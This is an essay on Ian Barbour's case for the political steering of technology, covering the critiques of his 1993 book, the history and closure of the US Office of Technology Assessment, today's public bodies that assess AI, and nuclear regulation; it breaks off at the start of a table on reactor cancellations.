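# Ian Barbour on technology assessment and the democratic control of technology

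## Why Barbour thought politics could steer technology

Ian Barbour (1923–2013) was an American physicist and theologian who argued that democracies can steer technology by political means. He wanted governments to study powerful technologies early, regulate them, give ordinary citizens a part in the decisions, and move research toward basic human needs. The early study, called technology assessment, examines the wide consequences of a technology to inform public decisions, and is ideally complete before the technology is in wide use. His fullest statement of the case is *Ethics in an Age of Technology* (1993), which covers farming, energy and computers, and the politics around them. His case depends on technology having no fixed course of its own, a claim that some of his sympathetic readers doubted.

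Barbour earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Chicago and a divinity degree at Yale, then taught both physics and religion at Carleton College in Minnesota (Simmons 1996, *Guest Editor's Introduction*). His publications began with cosmic-ray physics in the 1940s and turned to technology with *Science and Secularity* (1970), followed by *Technology, Environment, and Human Values* (1980), according to the bibliography *Publications by Ian G. Barbour* (1996). His 1993 book grew out of the Gifford Lectures, a long-established Scottish lectureship on religion and philosophy, which he gave at Aberdeen between 1989 and 1991. Parts of four of its nine chapters draw on the 1980 book, according to his *Acknowledgments*, and several chapters draw on his Carleton seminars on technology and public policy.

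### Three views and three models

Barbour's opening chapter, *Views of Technology*, sorts writers on technology into three camps. He defines technology as organized knowledge that "ordered systems of people and machines" apply to practical tasks. This definition includes institutions as well as hardware, which matters later because he thinks institutions are where people can intervene.

Writers in the first camp think technology frees people from hunger, disease and drudgery. One of them, the engineer Samuel Florman, thinks critics of technology romanticize the rural past. He argues that the public gets the technology it asks for through what it buys. He accepts that side effects are real, but thinks engineers can usually fix them and laypeople should leave the hard questions to experts. Barbour agrees that technology has benefits, but objects that harm can appear too late to fix. Shipyard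 workers breathed asbestos in the early 1940s, and the rise in their death rates became evident only in the late 1960s.

The second camp sees technology as a threat to human life and freedom. The French social critic Jacques Ellul blames "technique", a drive for efficiency and rational order that he finds in politics and private life as much as in factories. He thinks public opinion and the state end up serving technique, and that opposition fades as people come to depend on its products. Barbour classes this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, leaving little room for choice. Barbour objects partly on empirical grounds. He cites a survey of journal articles which found that philosophers and historians of broad trends often claim that technology determines history, whereas scholars who study particular technologies in detail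 usually notice various interests influencing the design. A determinist could answer that detailed studies miss the overall pattern, and one of Barbour's critics later said roughly that.

Barbour sides with the third camp, which sees technology as an instrument of power whose effects depend on its social setting. In an example from the historian Arnold Pacey, Western experts in India and what is now Bangladesh recommended in the 1960s importing large drilling rigs and diesel pumps from the West to dig and work wells. By 1975 two thirds of the pumps had broken down because their users lacked the skills and maintenance networks to keep them running. Pacey wanted experts to talk more with users, and he wanted power over such decisions to be shared more democratically.

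These camps tend to hold different models of how science, technology and society interact. In the linear model, common among the optimists, science leads to technology, technology then affects society, and the market determines what spreads. The organizers of the 1933 Chicago world's fair made this idea their slogan: "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." In the determinist model, technology is the driving force and science follows its needs. Barbour distinguishes a strict version, in which only one outcome is possible, from a weaker one, in which technological systems have strong tendencies that enough committed people could at least partly resist.

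In the contextual model, influence runs in every direction, so Barbour's diagram of it has six arrows, compared with two for the linear model. Inventors developed the steam engine with very little help from new science, while astronomers have depended on new technologies, from telescopes to rockets. Social and political interests also affect what engineers design. Barbour himself held this view, called contextualism, which leaves the most room for public policy. The camps correspond only loosely to the models. Some determinists are optimistic about where technology is heading, and a pessimist may believe that real choices exist but expect people to waste them out of greed.

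### From design to politics

Barbour uses the bicycle to show how social choices shape design, drawing on work by Bijker and Pinch. In the late nineteenth century, inventors built many kinds of bicycle and disagreed about the relative size of the wheels, the position of the seat, air tires and brakes. They had different riders in mind, among them workers, vacationers and racers, and different tests of success, such as safety, comfort and speed. Neither logic nor mechanics required the model that won. This is what Barbour means when he says that designs contain values. Somebody has to decide whom the machine is for and what it should do well, and engineering alone cannot settle either question.

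The bicycle example shows that a design could have turned out differently, but Barbour also needs to show that voters could have changed it, and no legislature plays a part in the story. His textile example is closer to politics because employers chose the machines in a struggle over power, and workers had to live with the choice. He writes that employers replaced workers with machines to gain control over labor as well as to save on wages, and that the spinning mule helped break the power of unions among skilled textile workers in nineteenth-century England.

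Barbour thought this argument was much stronger for technology than for science. In his first Gifford volume, he had concluded that sociologists who trace scientific theories to cultural interests go too far, because data still play a major role. In *Zygon's Dual Mission*, Barbour (2014) gave the example of pharmaceutical companies, which put billions into drugs for relatively minor ailments in rich countries and little into the debilitating diseases of poor ones.

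If a technology's design reflects particular interests, it matters whose interests they are. Barbour thinks that managers of corporations and government agencies make most decisions, and that they look after their own institutions. He thinks technical experts mostly work for these managers, whereas the sociologist Daniel Bell had forecast a society in which experts would make the decisions on rational grounds. Regulatory agencies are a weak check, since they recruit mainly from the industries they oversee. Barbour describes how car manufacturers, insurance and oil companies, labor unions and the highway construction industry together blocked American legislation to support railroads and mass transit.

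Barbour accepts private ownership and a free market as the basic framework, but he does not think customers can control managers on their own, as Florman would argue they do. Where wealth is unequal, the luxuries of a few people carry more weight in the market than the basic needs of many. Prices also leave out many social and environmental costs. And economic decisions discount the future at the current interest rate, so distant harm counts for very little. At 5 percent a year, a million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $7,600 today.

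Barbour concludes that people have to resolve conflicts over technology "primarily in the political arena" because the market gives too little weight to many of the people a technology affects. In his *Preface*, he lists the means as elected representatives, court challenges, advisory panels, and environmental and public interest groups. The aim is what he calls the redirection of technology, which means changing what people research and build so that it serves human and environmental values, rather than accepting or rejecting technology wholesale.

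Barbour names nine such values. For individuals, they are food and health, meaningful work and personal fulfillment; for society, they are social justice, participatory freedom and economic development. The environmental values are resource sustainability, environmental protection and respect for all forms of life. By participatory freedom Barbour means "participation in the decisions that affect one's life", not the absence of government regulation, so a rule that citizens helped to write can add to their freedom. The Gifford Lectures website's summary of the book says his ethics combines John Rawls's theory of justice, in which inequalities are judged by their effect on the worst off, with a broadly utilitarian concern for consequences. Barbour thought that people of different religious and philosophical commitments could support all nine values, and he singled out justice, participation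 and sustainability as often neglected in technology policy.

Barbour saw a difficulty in this argument. If corporate managers and their lobbies dominate decisions about technology, they will presumably try to dominate the legislature too, and his example of the railroads suggests they can succeed.

### Does technology have a momentum of its own?

The American Academy of Religion held a symposium on Barbour's lectures in Chicago in November 1994, and the journal *Zygon* published the papers in 1996, along with one the editor solicited later. The critics were friendly, and two of them, Roger Shinn and Frederick Ferré, had read the book in draft. No defender of free markets took part, so the papers are a poor test of Barbour's case against Florman, but they are a good test of his case against Ellul because the critics shared his aims and doubted that he could achieve them.

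In *Exploratory Ethics*, Shinn (1996) wrote that the framers of the US Constitution assumed elected members would understand the proposals they voted on. He thought that members of Congress now vote in every session on many matters they do not understand. Lobbies supply the expertise. He quoted a *Newsweek* estimate that interest groups had spent at least $300 million to defeat health care reform in 1994, more than the Democratic and Republican presidential nominees of 1988 and 1992 had spent combined. Shinn wrote that he and Barbour had both resisted Ellul's determinism, but that he now found Ellul "more persuasive, more threatening, than I wish". He added that perhaps the only solution to many problems is eschatological, meaning that it lies beyond history, in the kingdom of God.

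In *Birds, Barbour, and Boats*, the ethicist Robert Stivers (1996) described how power boats near his home on Puget Sound, in Washington State, drive the remaining birds off the water each spring and weaken the banks with their wash. He conceded that people make the boats, buy them for their own reasons, and could stop, but nobody in the community had ever decided to chase the birds away. "The sum of individual masteries does not add up to total mastery", he wrote. He added that if it were not boats, it would be lawn mowers or chain saws.

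Barbour (1996), in *Response to Critiques of Ethics in an Age of Technology*, agreed with Ellul that the whole network of technologies is more powerful than any single one and extremely difficult to redirect. But he attributed this difficulty to economic and political institutions, above all corporate lobbying and campaign contributions, not to technology itself. This matters because people can reform institutions. He called for public financing of longer blocks of television time for candidates and for limits on their advertising spending. He warned that despair is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had also suggested in *Views of Technology* that a technology can look autonomous because it gathers vested interests and institutional momentum once it is in use, so it should be examined earlier.

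This answers Shinn better than it answers Stivers. Shinn complained about money in politics, and Barbour offered campaign finance reform as a remedy, though he admitted that members of Congress were reluctant to change a system that benefits them. To Stivers he replied that a man who campaigns for laws to protect old-growth forests cannot really think himself powerless. That is a fair point, but Stivers had already granted that people can do something about any particular technology. He worried about the total amount of technology, which nobody chooses and which keeps growing while people deal with technologies one at a time. Campaign finance reform would not obviously address that.

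Soviet history is also a problem for the institutional diagnosis. Barbour's first chapter cites Bernard Gendron, a Marxist, who judged that Soviet workers were as alienated, Soviet factories as hierarchical and Soviet pollution as rampant as their American counterparts. If two such different economic systems produced such similar results, the machinery may matter more than Barbour allowed in his reply. Gendron's explanation was that a small group within the Communist party controlled production, so a few people held power in both countries. This fits Barbour's view, but it leaves him short of large examples of an industrial economy in which workers and citizens make the decisions. He offered Shinn the movement for small-scale "appropriate" technology as evidence, but admitted that only a minority of people practice it.

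In *Technology and the Future*, Ferré (1996) wrote that Barbour's proposals presuppose such large changes in what industrial societies value that they look like impossible dreams, yet he wished Barbour had dreamed more freely. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, Ferré argued that ideals drive historical change as well as circumstances, sometimes long before anyone can realize those ideals. The Berlin Wall fell under economic and military pressure, but hopes for democracy and human dignity had been influencing events for decades. Barbour remarked that people usually accuse him of being too visionary. He thought a vision attracts people because it is a real possibility, even if they expect to achieve only fragments of it.

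He then distinguished hope, which is long-range and always necessary, from optimism, which concerns immediate prospects and varies with events. He saw some grounds for optimism when he finished the book, since the Berlin Wall had come down and twelve years of Republican presidents were drawing to a close. By the time he replied to his critics, he had lost most of that optimism because the 1994 election had produced a Republican-controlled Congress. He still believed that citizens can be politically effective when enough of them are concerned, and he pointed to the abolition of slavery in most nations and to the opportunities that women and minorities had gained in the previous thirty years. Those cases show that entrenched institutions can change, but they also suggest that such change takes a long time.

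### Barbour and writing on AI

The book's *Contents* page lists a section on artificial intelligence in the chapter on computers, but Barbour seems to have had little influence on the people who now write about governing AI. A brief search of the web and one preprint server found no work on AI governance that cites him. This is thin evidence, and his work has at least reached computing students, since a copy of his *Views of Technology*, printed out in January 2021, is among the course files of the computer science department at the University of California, Davis. Still, without a documented link, similarities between his proposals and current AI policy do not prove that he influenced it.

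*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is one of the closer parallels to Barbour's view. It charts attitudes to AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organizational habit, that stand between a capability and its effects. People who see only the power are technological determinists. The three authors put many heads of AI companies in this group and, to their surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics. People who see only the bottlenecks treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously and call for institutional reform. Two of them had similarly rejected utopian and dystopian visions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April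 2025.

Barbour would have recognized the position, including the idea that enthusiasts and critics can share a determinist premise. But he wrote mainly about power, meaning who chooses a technology, who gains from it and who carries the risk, while Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned with pace and with spreading the benefits. In medicine, for example, they ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster, since AI may speed up the discovery of drugs without shortening clinical trials. They expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI's capabilities. Barbour's program depends on something like this being true, because a study done before deployment is useful only if a legislature has time to act on it.

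## Technology assessment and the US Office of Technology Assessment

In *Views of Technology*, Barbour describes technology assessment as judging a new technology by many standards, not only economic ones, and tracing its effects in many directions while people can still change course easily. The idea was more than twenty years old when he wrote that. Joseph Coates, a program manager at the US National Science Foundation, had defined it as the systematic study of how introducing, extending or modifying a technology may affect society, with special emphasis on unintended, indirect and delayed effects. His definition appears in *Technology Assessment and Genetics*, an article in the journal *Theological Studies*.

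Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology. In *Science, Religion, and the Counterculture*, Barbour (1975) called the office a promising development. He wrote that developers had in the past been quick to announce a technology's direct, short-term benefits, while its indirect consequences became evident only once jobs and investments were at stake. He expected the OTA to study long-range effects before then and to involve the groups likely to be affected. The office lasted 23 years, which makes it the best available test of his proposal.

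### Cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment

Barbour's chapter on controlling technology also covers two narrower methods, cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment. The economist Tyler Cowen describes cost-benefit analysis as a method in which an analyst takes most of the world as given and asks whether a single policy change is desirable. The analyst lists the costs and benefits, uses market evidence to put a dollar value on each, discounts future ones, and adds everything up to one figure.

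Barbour complained that distant harm is steeply discounted. The discount comes from a formula in which a loss of L dollars in t years, discounted at an annual rate r, counts today as L / (1 + r)^t. At 5 percent, a loss of $1 billion in 100 years counts as about $7.6 million, because 1.05^100 is about 131.5. An analyst who follows the formula will therefore advise against spending $8 million now to prevent that loss. The result depends heavily on the rate, since the same loss counts as about $138 million at 2 percent and about $1.2 million at 7 percent.

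Discounting has a reasonable justification, since $7.6 million invested at 5 percent would grow to $1 billion in a century, enough to compensate the people who suffer the loss. But discounting doesn't ensure that anyone sets that money aside, and money can't make up for some losses, such as a death or the extinction of a species. Discounting also matters well within a lifetime. Barbour notes that the effects of carcinogens may not show up for 25 years or more, and at 5 percent a harm 25 years away counts for only about 30 percent of its value.

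Steven Kelman of Harvard's Kennedy School objected to cost-benefit analysis on ethical grounds. He held that some actions are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and that analysts should not put prices on things nobody trades. Many readers replied to him in print, including DeLong in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Barbour's objection in *Views of Technology* is milder. He accepts economic efficiency as one test but also wants justice, participation, environmental protection and long-term sustainability considered.

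Risk assessors estimate how likely particular harms are and how bad they would be. They can show that one reactor design is safer than another, but they start from harms that somebody has already thought of, and they need not consider who gets the electricity or whether a town wants the plant. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, also worries that risk assessment too often leaves technical people to judge their own work, according to the Times Higher Education review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*.

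A technology assessment can include both kinds of study and also cover effects that neither would pick up, but it gives no single answer. A reader who learns that a machine will raise output, put farm laborers out of work and reduce pollution still has to decide how much each of these matters. Barbour would not have minded, because he thought such conflicts belonged in politics. However, the lack of a single answer makes an assessment easier to ignore than a number.

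### "To study and to recommend but not to act"

The OTA began with Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science. At his request, the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Harvey Brooks of Harvard, which produced *Technology* (1969). The panel included the historian Melvin Kranzberg, whom Barbour later placed among the optimists. The panel first meant to study past failures and ask how to do better, but it designed an institution instead because technologies turned out to be too varied for it to find a reasonable number of representative cases.

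In the chapter *Approaches and Recommendations*, the panel wrote that a new assessment body should have the power "to study and to recommend but not to act". It should neither promote nor license any technology. The panel doubted that an agency with the power to forbid technologies could resist the political pressure it would attract. It also thought that choosing between technologies means choosing between people's conflicting interests, and that elected politicians should make those choices. The panel admitted that it was paradoxical to want a body that was both neutral and influential, and proposed placing it close to the President and Congress. It also asked for ombudsmen to speak for interests too weak or diffuse to have their own spokesmen.

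Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress created the office mainly because many members wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch, which had its own experts on projects such as the supersonic airliner and missile defense. Concern about the environment had produced the idea of technology assessment, but it did less to get the bill passed.

Opponents called the idea "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology, and that the government should charge each polluter a fee. Ruff's fee is a good way to deal with known pollutants, but it would have done nothing about chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, until somebody discovered the damage. Daddario answered that he did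 not intend to regulate every gadget, and afterward he and his allies presented the office mainly as a source of information.

The House passed the bill 256 to 118 in February 1972, after Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, had amended it to remove the President's appointees from the governing board. Richard Nixon signed it that October. The Act, reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, gives the office the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but the office could not operate its own laboratories or test facilities.

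### How the office worked

Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the Senate and the House. A study usually began when the chairman of a congressional committee asked for one, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. The staff checked that they had the resources and that interest was broad and bipartisan, and the director then took a proposal to the board for approval.

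The staff then assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. The staff did not want the panel to agree. Peter Blair, an assistant director, explained in 1994 that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably would not have asked for the study. Staff and contractors did the research, up to a hundred outside reviewers read the draft, and the board decided whether to release it. By Blair's account, a typical study took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000. It set out options with their likely consequences and seldom recommended anything.

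This arrangement let politicians accept a study without accepting its implications. Blair described a board member who voted to release a controversial report on the textile industry and the next day put out a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair defended him, arguing that he had first confirmed that the staff did the work properly and then spoken for his constituents.

The office's first study concerned generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, also chaired a health subcommittee, where drug manufacturers and government experts had contradicted each other about whether generic alternatives were feasible. The plan had been to consult the office's advisory council of outside experts before approving any study, but the council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and Daddario, by then the office's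 first director, agreed to go ahead. In July 1974, the study panel reported that existing standards did not ensure that chemically equivalent drugs would act the same way in the body, and it recommended an official list of interchangeable products. The Food and Drug Administration issued rules on the subject in 1977 and published a list in 1980. The OTA study was not the only reason for these changes, since states that wanted pharmacists to substitute cheaper drugs had also been asking for a list.

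That result was useful, but it did not give early warning, because generic drugs were already on sale and the senators already had a dispute to settle. According to Kunkle, this became the pattern. Harold Brown, the chairman of the advisory council, resigned in 1975 after the board pushed the council aside. Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up his own list of priorities for study and lasted about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, surveyed the committees each year about their needs, and the office's reputation grew. In 1994 Blair said that the committees of Congress determined the office's activities almost totally. Committees mostly ask about problems they already have, so an office that takes its questions from them will tend to miss the technologies nobody is arguing about yet, which were the ones Barbour most wanted it to study.

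### Can Congress understand what it votes on?

Shinn had complained that members of Congress vote on many matters they do not understand. He added that decisions were moving from the floor of Congress to committees and their staffs, through channels where "conniving is easily concealed". He acknowledged that the National Academy of Sciences gave some help, but pointed out that scientists are not wholly disinterested when they judge proposals they care about, and that the average citizen does not know the academy exists.

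Barbour replied that things had been worse a generation earlier, when virtually the only experts on a technology worked for the companies or agencies promoting it. He said Congress had since gained other sources of advice, including the academy, the OTA, universities and public interest groups. But he thought the problem of lobbying was getting worse.

Barbour was right that the supply of independent advice had improved, but that doesn't show that members used it. The OTA probably did little about the shift of power that worried Shinn, because it worked for committee chairmen, who were already the best-informed people in Congress. It did also send summaries to every member and publish its reports. Barbour gave his reply in Chicago on November 20, 1994, less than two weeks after the election that brought in a Republican Congress. Sadly, the OTA no longer existed by the time *Zygon* printed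 the reply in March 1996.

### The closure

The OTA closed on September 29, 1995. Republican leaders had promised to cut spending and streamline the federal government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on pending legislation, could take over many of the OTA's duties. Some members also complained that a report that took two years arrived too late to help with a bill. The new Congress had not appointed members to the OTA's board when the office closed.

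Defenders had answered the charge of duplication long before. In the 1972 debate Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that the General Accounting Office examined programs "after the fact", whereas the new office would look ahead. The head of the research service thought his staff could take on assessments, but conceded that it had no experience of defending controversial findings in public. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, puts the OTA's annual budget at about $31 million in the dollars of his day. The office itself documented a case in which one of its studies helped the government save more than $500 million, enough to fund roughly sixteen years of operation if the figure is right. Saving money, however, was only a small part of what Barbour hoped for.

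Kunkle observed that the OTA survived its early years by becoming responsive and avoiding controversy, which allowed critics to say plausibly that another agency might do the same work. The 1969 panel had worried that a powerful assessment agency would collapse under political pressure, but the OTA collapsed even though it had almost no power, perhaps because so few people outside Congress would notice the loss.

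Congress later rebuilt part of the OTA's function inside the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to Sargent's Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. The OTA had produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to an AIP science policy bulletin, though many were shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 the GAO opened a new science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. An outside review recommended strengthening the GAO and the CRS, but Sargent notes that the reviewers did not evaluate bringing back the OTA.

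### Whose values went into the studies?

Richard Sclove, a longtime advocate of citizen participation, wants to revive technology assessment but not the old OTA. He thinks the office produced useful studies but gave a false impression of objectivity. Its analysts routinely examined how a technology would affect economic growth, health, safety and national security. Sclove asks why they did not as routinely examine its effects on satisfaction at work, parenting, or the power of corporations over workers and towns. Nobody can study every effect, so choosing which ones to study is a judgment about what matters. He thinks the office should have been open about making that judgment.

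This criticism applies to the OTA but largely not to Barbour, whose list of values includes meaningful work and participation. Sclove also wrote that the office generally overlooked the combined effects of several unrelated technologies. Stivers had a similar worry about power boats and lawn mowers, and assessing one technology at a time will not resolve it.

Sclove's main complaint is that the OTA never found a way to include the informed views of ordinary people. The office drew on nearly 5,000 outside panelists and workshop participants a year, but these were mostly experts and representatives of organized interests. Unlike a business with a trade association, a person who will live near a waste site in twenty years has no organization to send someone to an advisory panel. The 1969 panel had proposed its ombudsmen for people in this position. By 2010 European agencies had developed methods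 for consulting ordinary citizens, and Sclove reported that these typically took 2 to 12 months, compared with two years for an OTA report.

### Too early to know, too late to change

A better-designed office would still face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

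Barbour's argument about vested interests and momentum addresses the second half of the dilemma well. The first half is harder for him, as one of his own examples shows. He writes in *Views of Technology* that no scientist had anticipated the hole in the ozone layer. A careful assessment of chlorofluorocarbons when they came on the market, around 1930, would probably have been favorable, since they were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike the refrigerants they replaced.

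The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work Barbour discusses, thought that when stakes are high and knowledge is poor, people should give predictions of disaster priority over predictions of benefit. That rule would not have helped in 1930 because nobody had made the relevant prediction. Collingridge advised assuming that some decisions will turn out to be mistakes and preferring technologies that can be altered or abandoned cheaply. The 1969 panel had likewise urged decision makers to give more weight to keeping future options open. This seems the best repair for Barbour's proposal because assessors would no longer have to predict the particular harm, only judge how hard it would be to reverse the decision. It is also a reason to assess a technology repeatedly as it spreads.

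The dilemma is weaker when people can already see a technology's likely effects. Villagers in South Asia, for example, could have told anyone who asked that they had no spare parts or mechanics for imported diesel pumps. Many of the effects Barbour cared about, such as who will own a machine and who will lose work to it, are similarly visible.

### Government assessment of AI

Several public bodies now examine AI, and each does part of what Barbour had in mind. The GAO comes closest to the OTA in method. In 2025 it published a technology assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects, including energy and water use and risks to people, and offered Congress policy options. The GAO can advise but cannot stop or license a product. Its study was also hardly early in Barbour's sense, since it came more than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

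The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, assesses technology at an earlier stage. Its staff test some of the most capable models before release, by agreement with the companies that make them. Much of this work concerns a model's capabilities and behaviour, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The institute has also studied effects on people, including political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots. It was set up as a research body inside a government department, without a regulator's power to block a release.

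The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a narrower job. The Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and told it to run voluntary agreements and tests with developers, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department did not include jobs, schooling or the distribution of wealth. It also asked the center to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The 1969 panel would have objected to this, since it wanted to keep evaluation separate from promotion.

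The two testing bodies can run experiments on the technology itself, which Congress forbade the OTA to do. But the OTA's board could subpoena documents, while the testers began with whatever access companies agreed to give. Pre-release testing also comes late. By the time a model is ready for outside tests, its developer has spent heavily on training it and has customers waiting. Barbour hoped to act before this sort of vested interest formed. Testers at that stage may persuade a company to strengthen a safeguard, but they are much less likely to influence what it set out to build.

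## Regulation and citizen participation: nuclear power

In *Views of Technology*, Barbour grants that subjects such as radioactive waste and acid rain are hard, but he rejects Samuel Florman's conclusion that they should be left to experts. Florman thought no citizen could learn enough about them to choose a policy, and that public debate on them only caused anxiety and erratic politics.

He replies that experts' judgments are not as free of values as they claim, and that people with power seldom use it objectively when their own interests are at stake. Planners in the French and Russian revolutions also thought they were deciding for the good of all. He concludes that "social controls over the controllers are always essential". Shapiro (2005), in *Deliberative, Independent Technocracy v. Democratic Politics*, finds merit in both positions. Regulators need technical skill because nobody can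 regulate what they do not understand, but the specialization that gives them this skill also makes them an interest group, unrepresentative of everyone else.

Barbour's reply shows that somebody must be able to overrule the experts, but not that ordinary citizens should do it, since a minister, a court or a rival group of experts might serve as well. It also leaves open what a citizen should do when two physicists disagree about a cooling system. A better argument for giving citizens this power is that technology affects everyone and is therefore a matter for democracy. Books & Ideas' *To Your Machines, Citizens* (2026) summarizes a recent book by the French philosopher Barbin in this way. The argument would hold even if experts were perfectly disinterested, and Barbour has a version of it in his idea of participatory freedom.

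Congress had heard the same dispute when it was designing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories told a House subcommittee that experts must make the assessments. Raphael Kasper of George Washington University thought it dangerous to believe that the public could no longer decide such things rationally, but admitted that hardly anyone had explained how the public would take part. Emmanuel Mesthene of Harvard expected technocracy if experts decided and chaos if the public did, and said nobody had yet found a third way. The OTA's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* traces how the public lost its seats on the office's governing board. In the first bill, in 1967, all five members came from the public. Later bills gave the public seven of thirteen seats, then six of fourteen, then four of eleven, and the final Act gave it none.

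### Acceptable risk and distant generations

The IAEA's *Nuclear Power as a Public Issue* proposes that political institutions decide how much risk society will accept and that risk analysts then work out how to stay within it. This answers part of the question Barbour left open, because a citizen can have a sensible opinion about what chance of an accident a town should bear without being able to calculate the chance of a pipe breaking.

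However, politicians get the numbers from analysts, who can be wrong about how much they know. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large study of reactor safety, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The study's summary compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident with the risk of being killed by a meteorite. Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

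In the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation reached the public. Over the next few days, some NRC experts feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Others thought, correctly, that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, the chapter on Thursday is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and the chapter on Friday "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". Because the experts disagreed, residents who wanted to defer to them that weekend would have had to decide which ones to trust.

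Barbour blames Three Mile Island and the far worse Chernobyl disaster of 1986 on human error, faulty equipment, poor design and unreliable safety procedures. He also has a political objection to technologies of this size, which would apply even if reactors were perfectly safe. In the preface to his Gifford Lectures, he writes that such technologies need large investments and centralized management, which make it harder for workers to participate and for legislatures to regulate.

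Nuclear waste raises the further problem that most of the people at risk do not exist yet. Barbour notes that today's waste will endanger anyone exposed to it 10,000 years from now. Discounting is useless over such a period because, even at 1 percent a year, a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, counts for far less than a trillionth of a cent if it is 10,000 years away. Somebody has to decide how far ahead to protect people. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose 10,000 years for the repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A federal appeals court rejected that limit in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the greatest exposure might come much later. The agency then extended its standard to a million years.

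Geologists can estimate when a nuclear waste container will leak, but they can't determine what we owe people living 300,000 years from now. In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) argued against burying the waste permanently and preferred storage that later generations could monitor and reopen. Citizen participation can't help here as much as Barbour would like, because future people cannot attend a hearing and the citizens who do attend may be happy to pass the burden on to them. He therefore needs his principles of justice and sustainability to restrain the majority as well as the experts.

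### Regulators and the industry they regulate

Barbour attributes regulatory failure to people and incentives. Staff who come to an agency from the industry bring its outlook with them, and legislative committees, agencies and companies form three-way alliances to promote technologies such as nuclear energy and pesticides. The committee can offer money and favorable laws, the agency contracts and permits, and the companies jobs and campaign contributions. Barbour had been interested in such arrangements for decades. In *Science and the Social Order*, a chapter of an earlier book, he wrote that the institutional setting of a discovery such as atomic energy often determines its consequences.

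The early American nuclear industry fits his description closely. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission mostly shared its enthusiasm for nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. But in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1977 it abolished the committee. This supports Barbour against Ellul, because a legislature reformed the institutions behind a powerful technology.

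The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found signs that the earlier promotional attitude still influenced the NRC after the reform. The agency probably could not have avoided this entirely, since in 1975 most people who understood reactors had worked for the industry, the navy or the Atomic Energy Commission. A ban on hiring them would have made the NRC more independent but left it without the expertise it needed.

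Outside experts offered a partial remedy. In hearings that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, cross-examined government witnesses about emergency cooling systems and revealed doubts about the systems among the government's own specialists. Fiorino remarks in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that such disputes drew more experts into politics, although many observers had expected expert knowledge to take the politics out of them. The experts' involvement was messy, but it helped citizens, who can often tell when a witness is not answering a question even if they cannot check a calculation.

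Citizens could also try to influence nuclear regulation through the courts. In *Risk and Democracy*, Bazelon argued that courts play an important but often misunderstood part in regulating technological risks. As a federal appeals judge, he had ruled in 1976 that the NRC had not examined nuclear waste thoroughly enough in proceedings connected with the Vermont Yankee plant. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in 1978, holding that judges may not invent extra procedures for an agency and that Congress and the states must judge whether nuclear energy was a mistake. Barbour would have liked the second point, but the first made court challenges less useful as a means of citizen influence, which is how he regarded them.

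### Did public opposition stop new plants?

Barbour claims that public opposition did as much as rising costs to stop plans for new nuclear plants in almost all Western nations. The best early figures for the United States are in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Utilities often gave more than one reason for a cancellation, so the counts below overlap.

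| Reason the utilities gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
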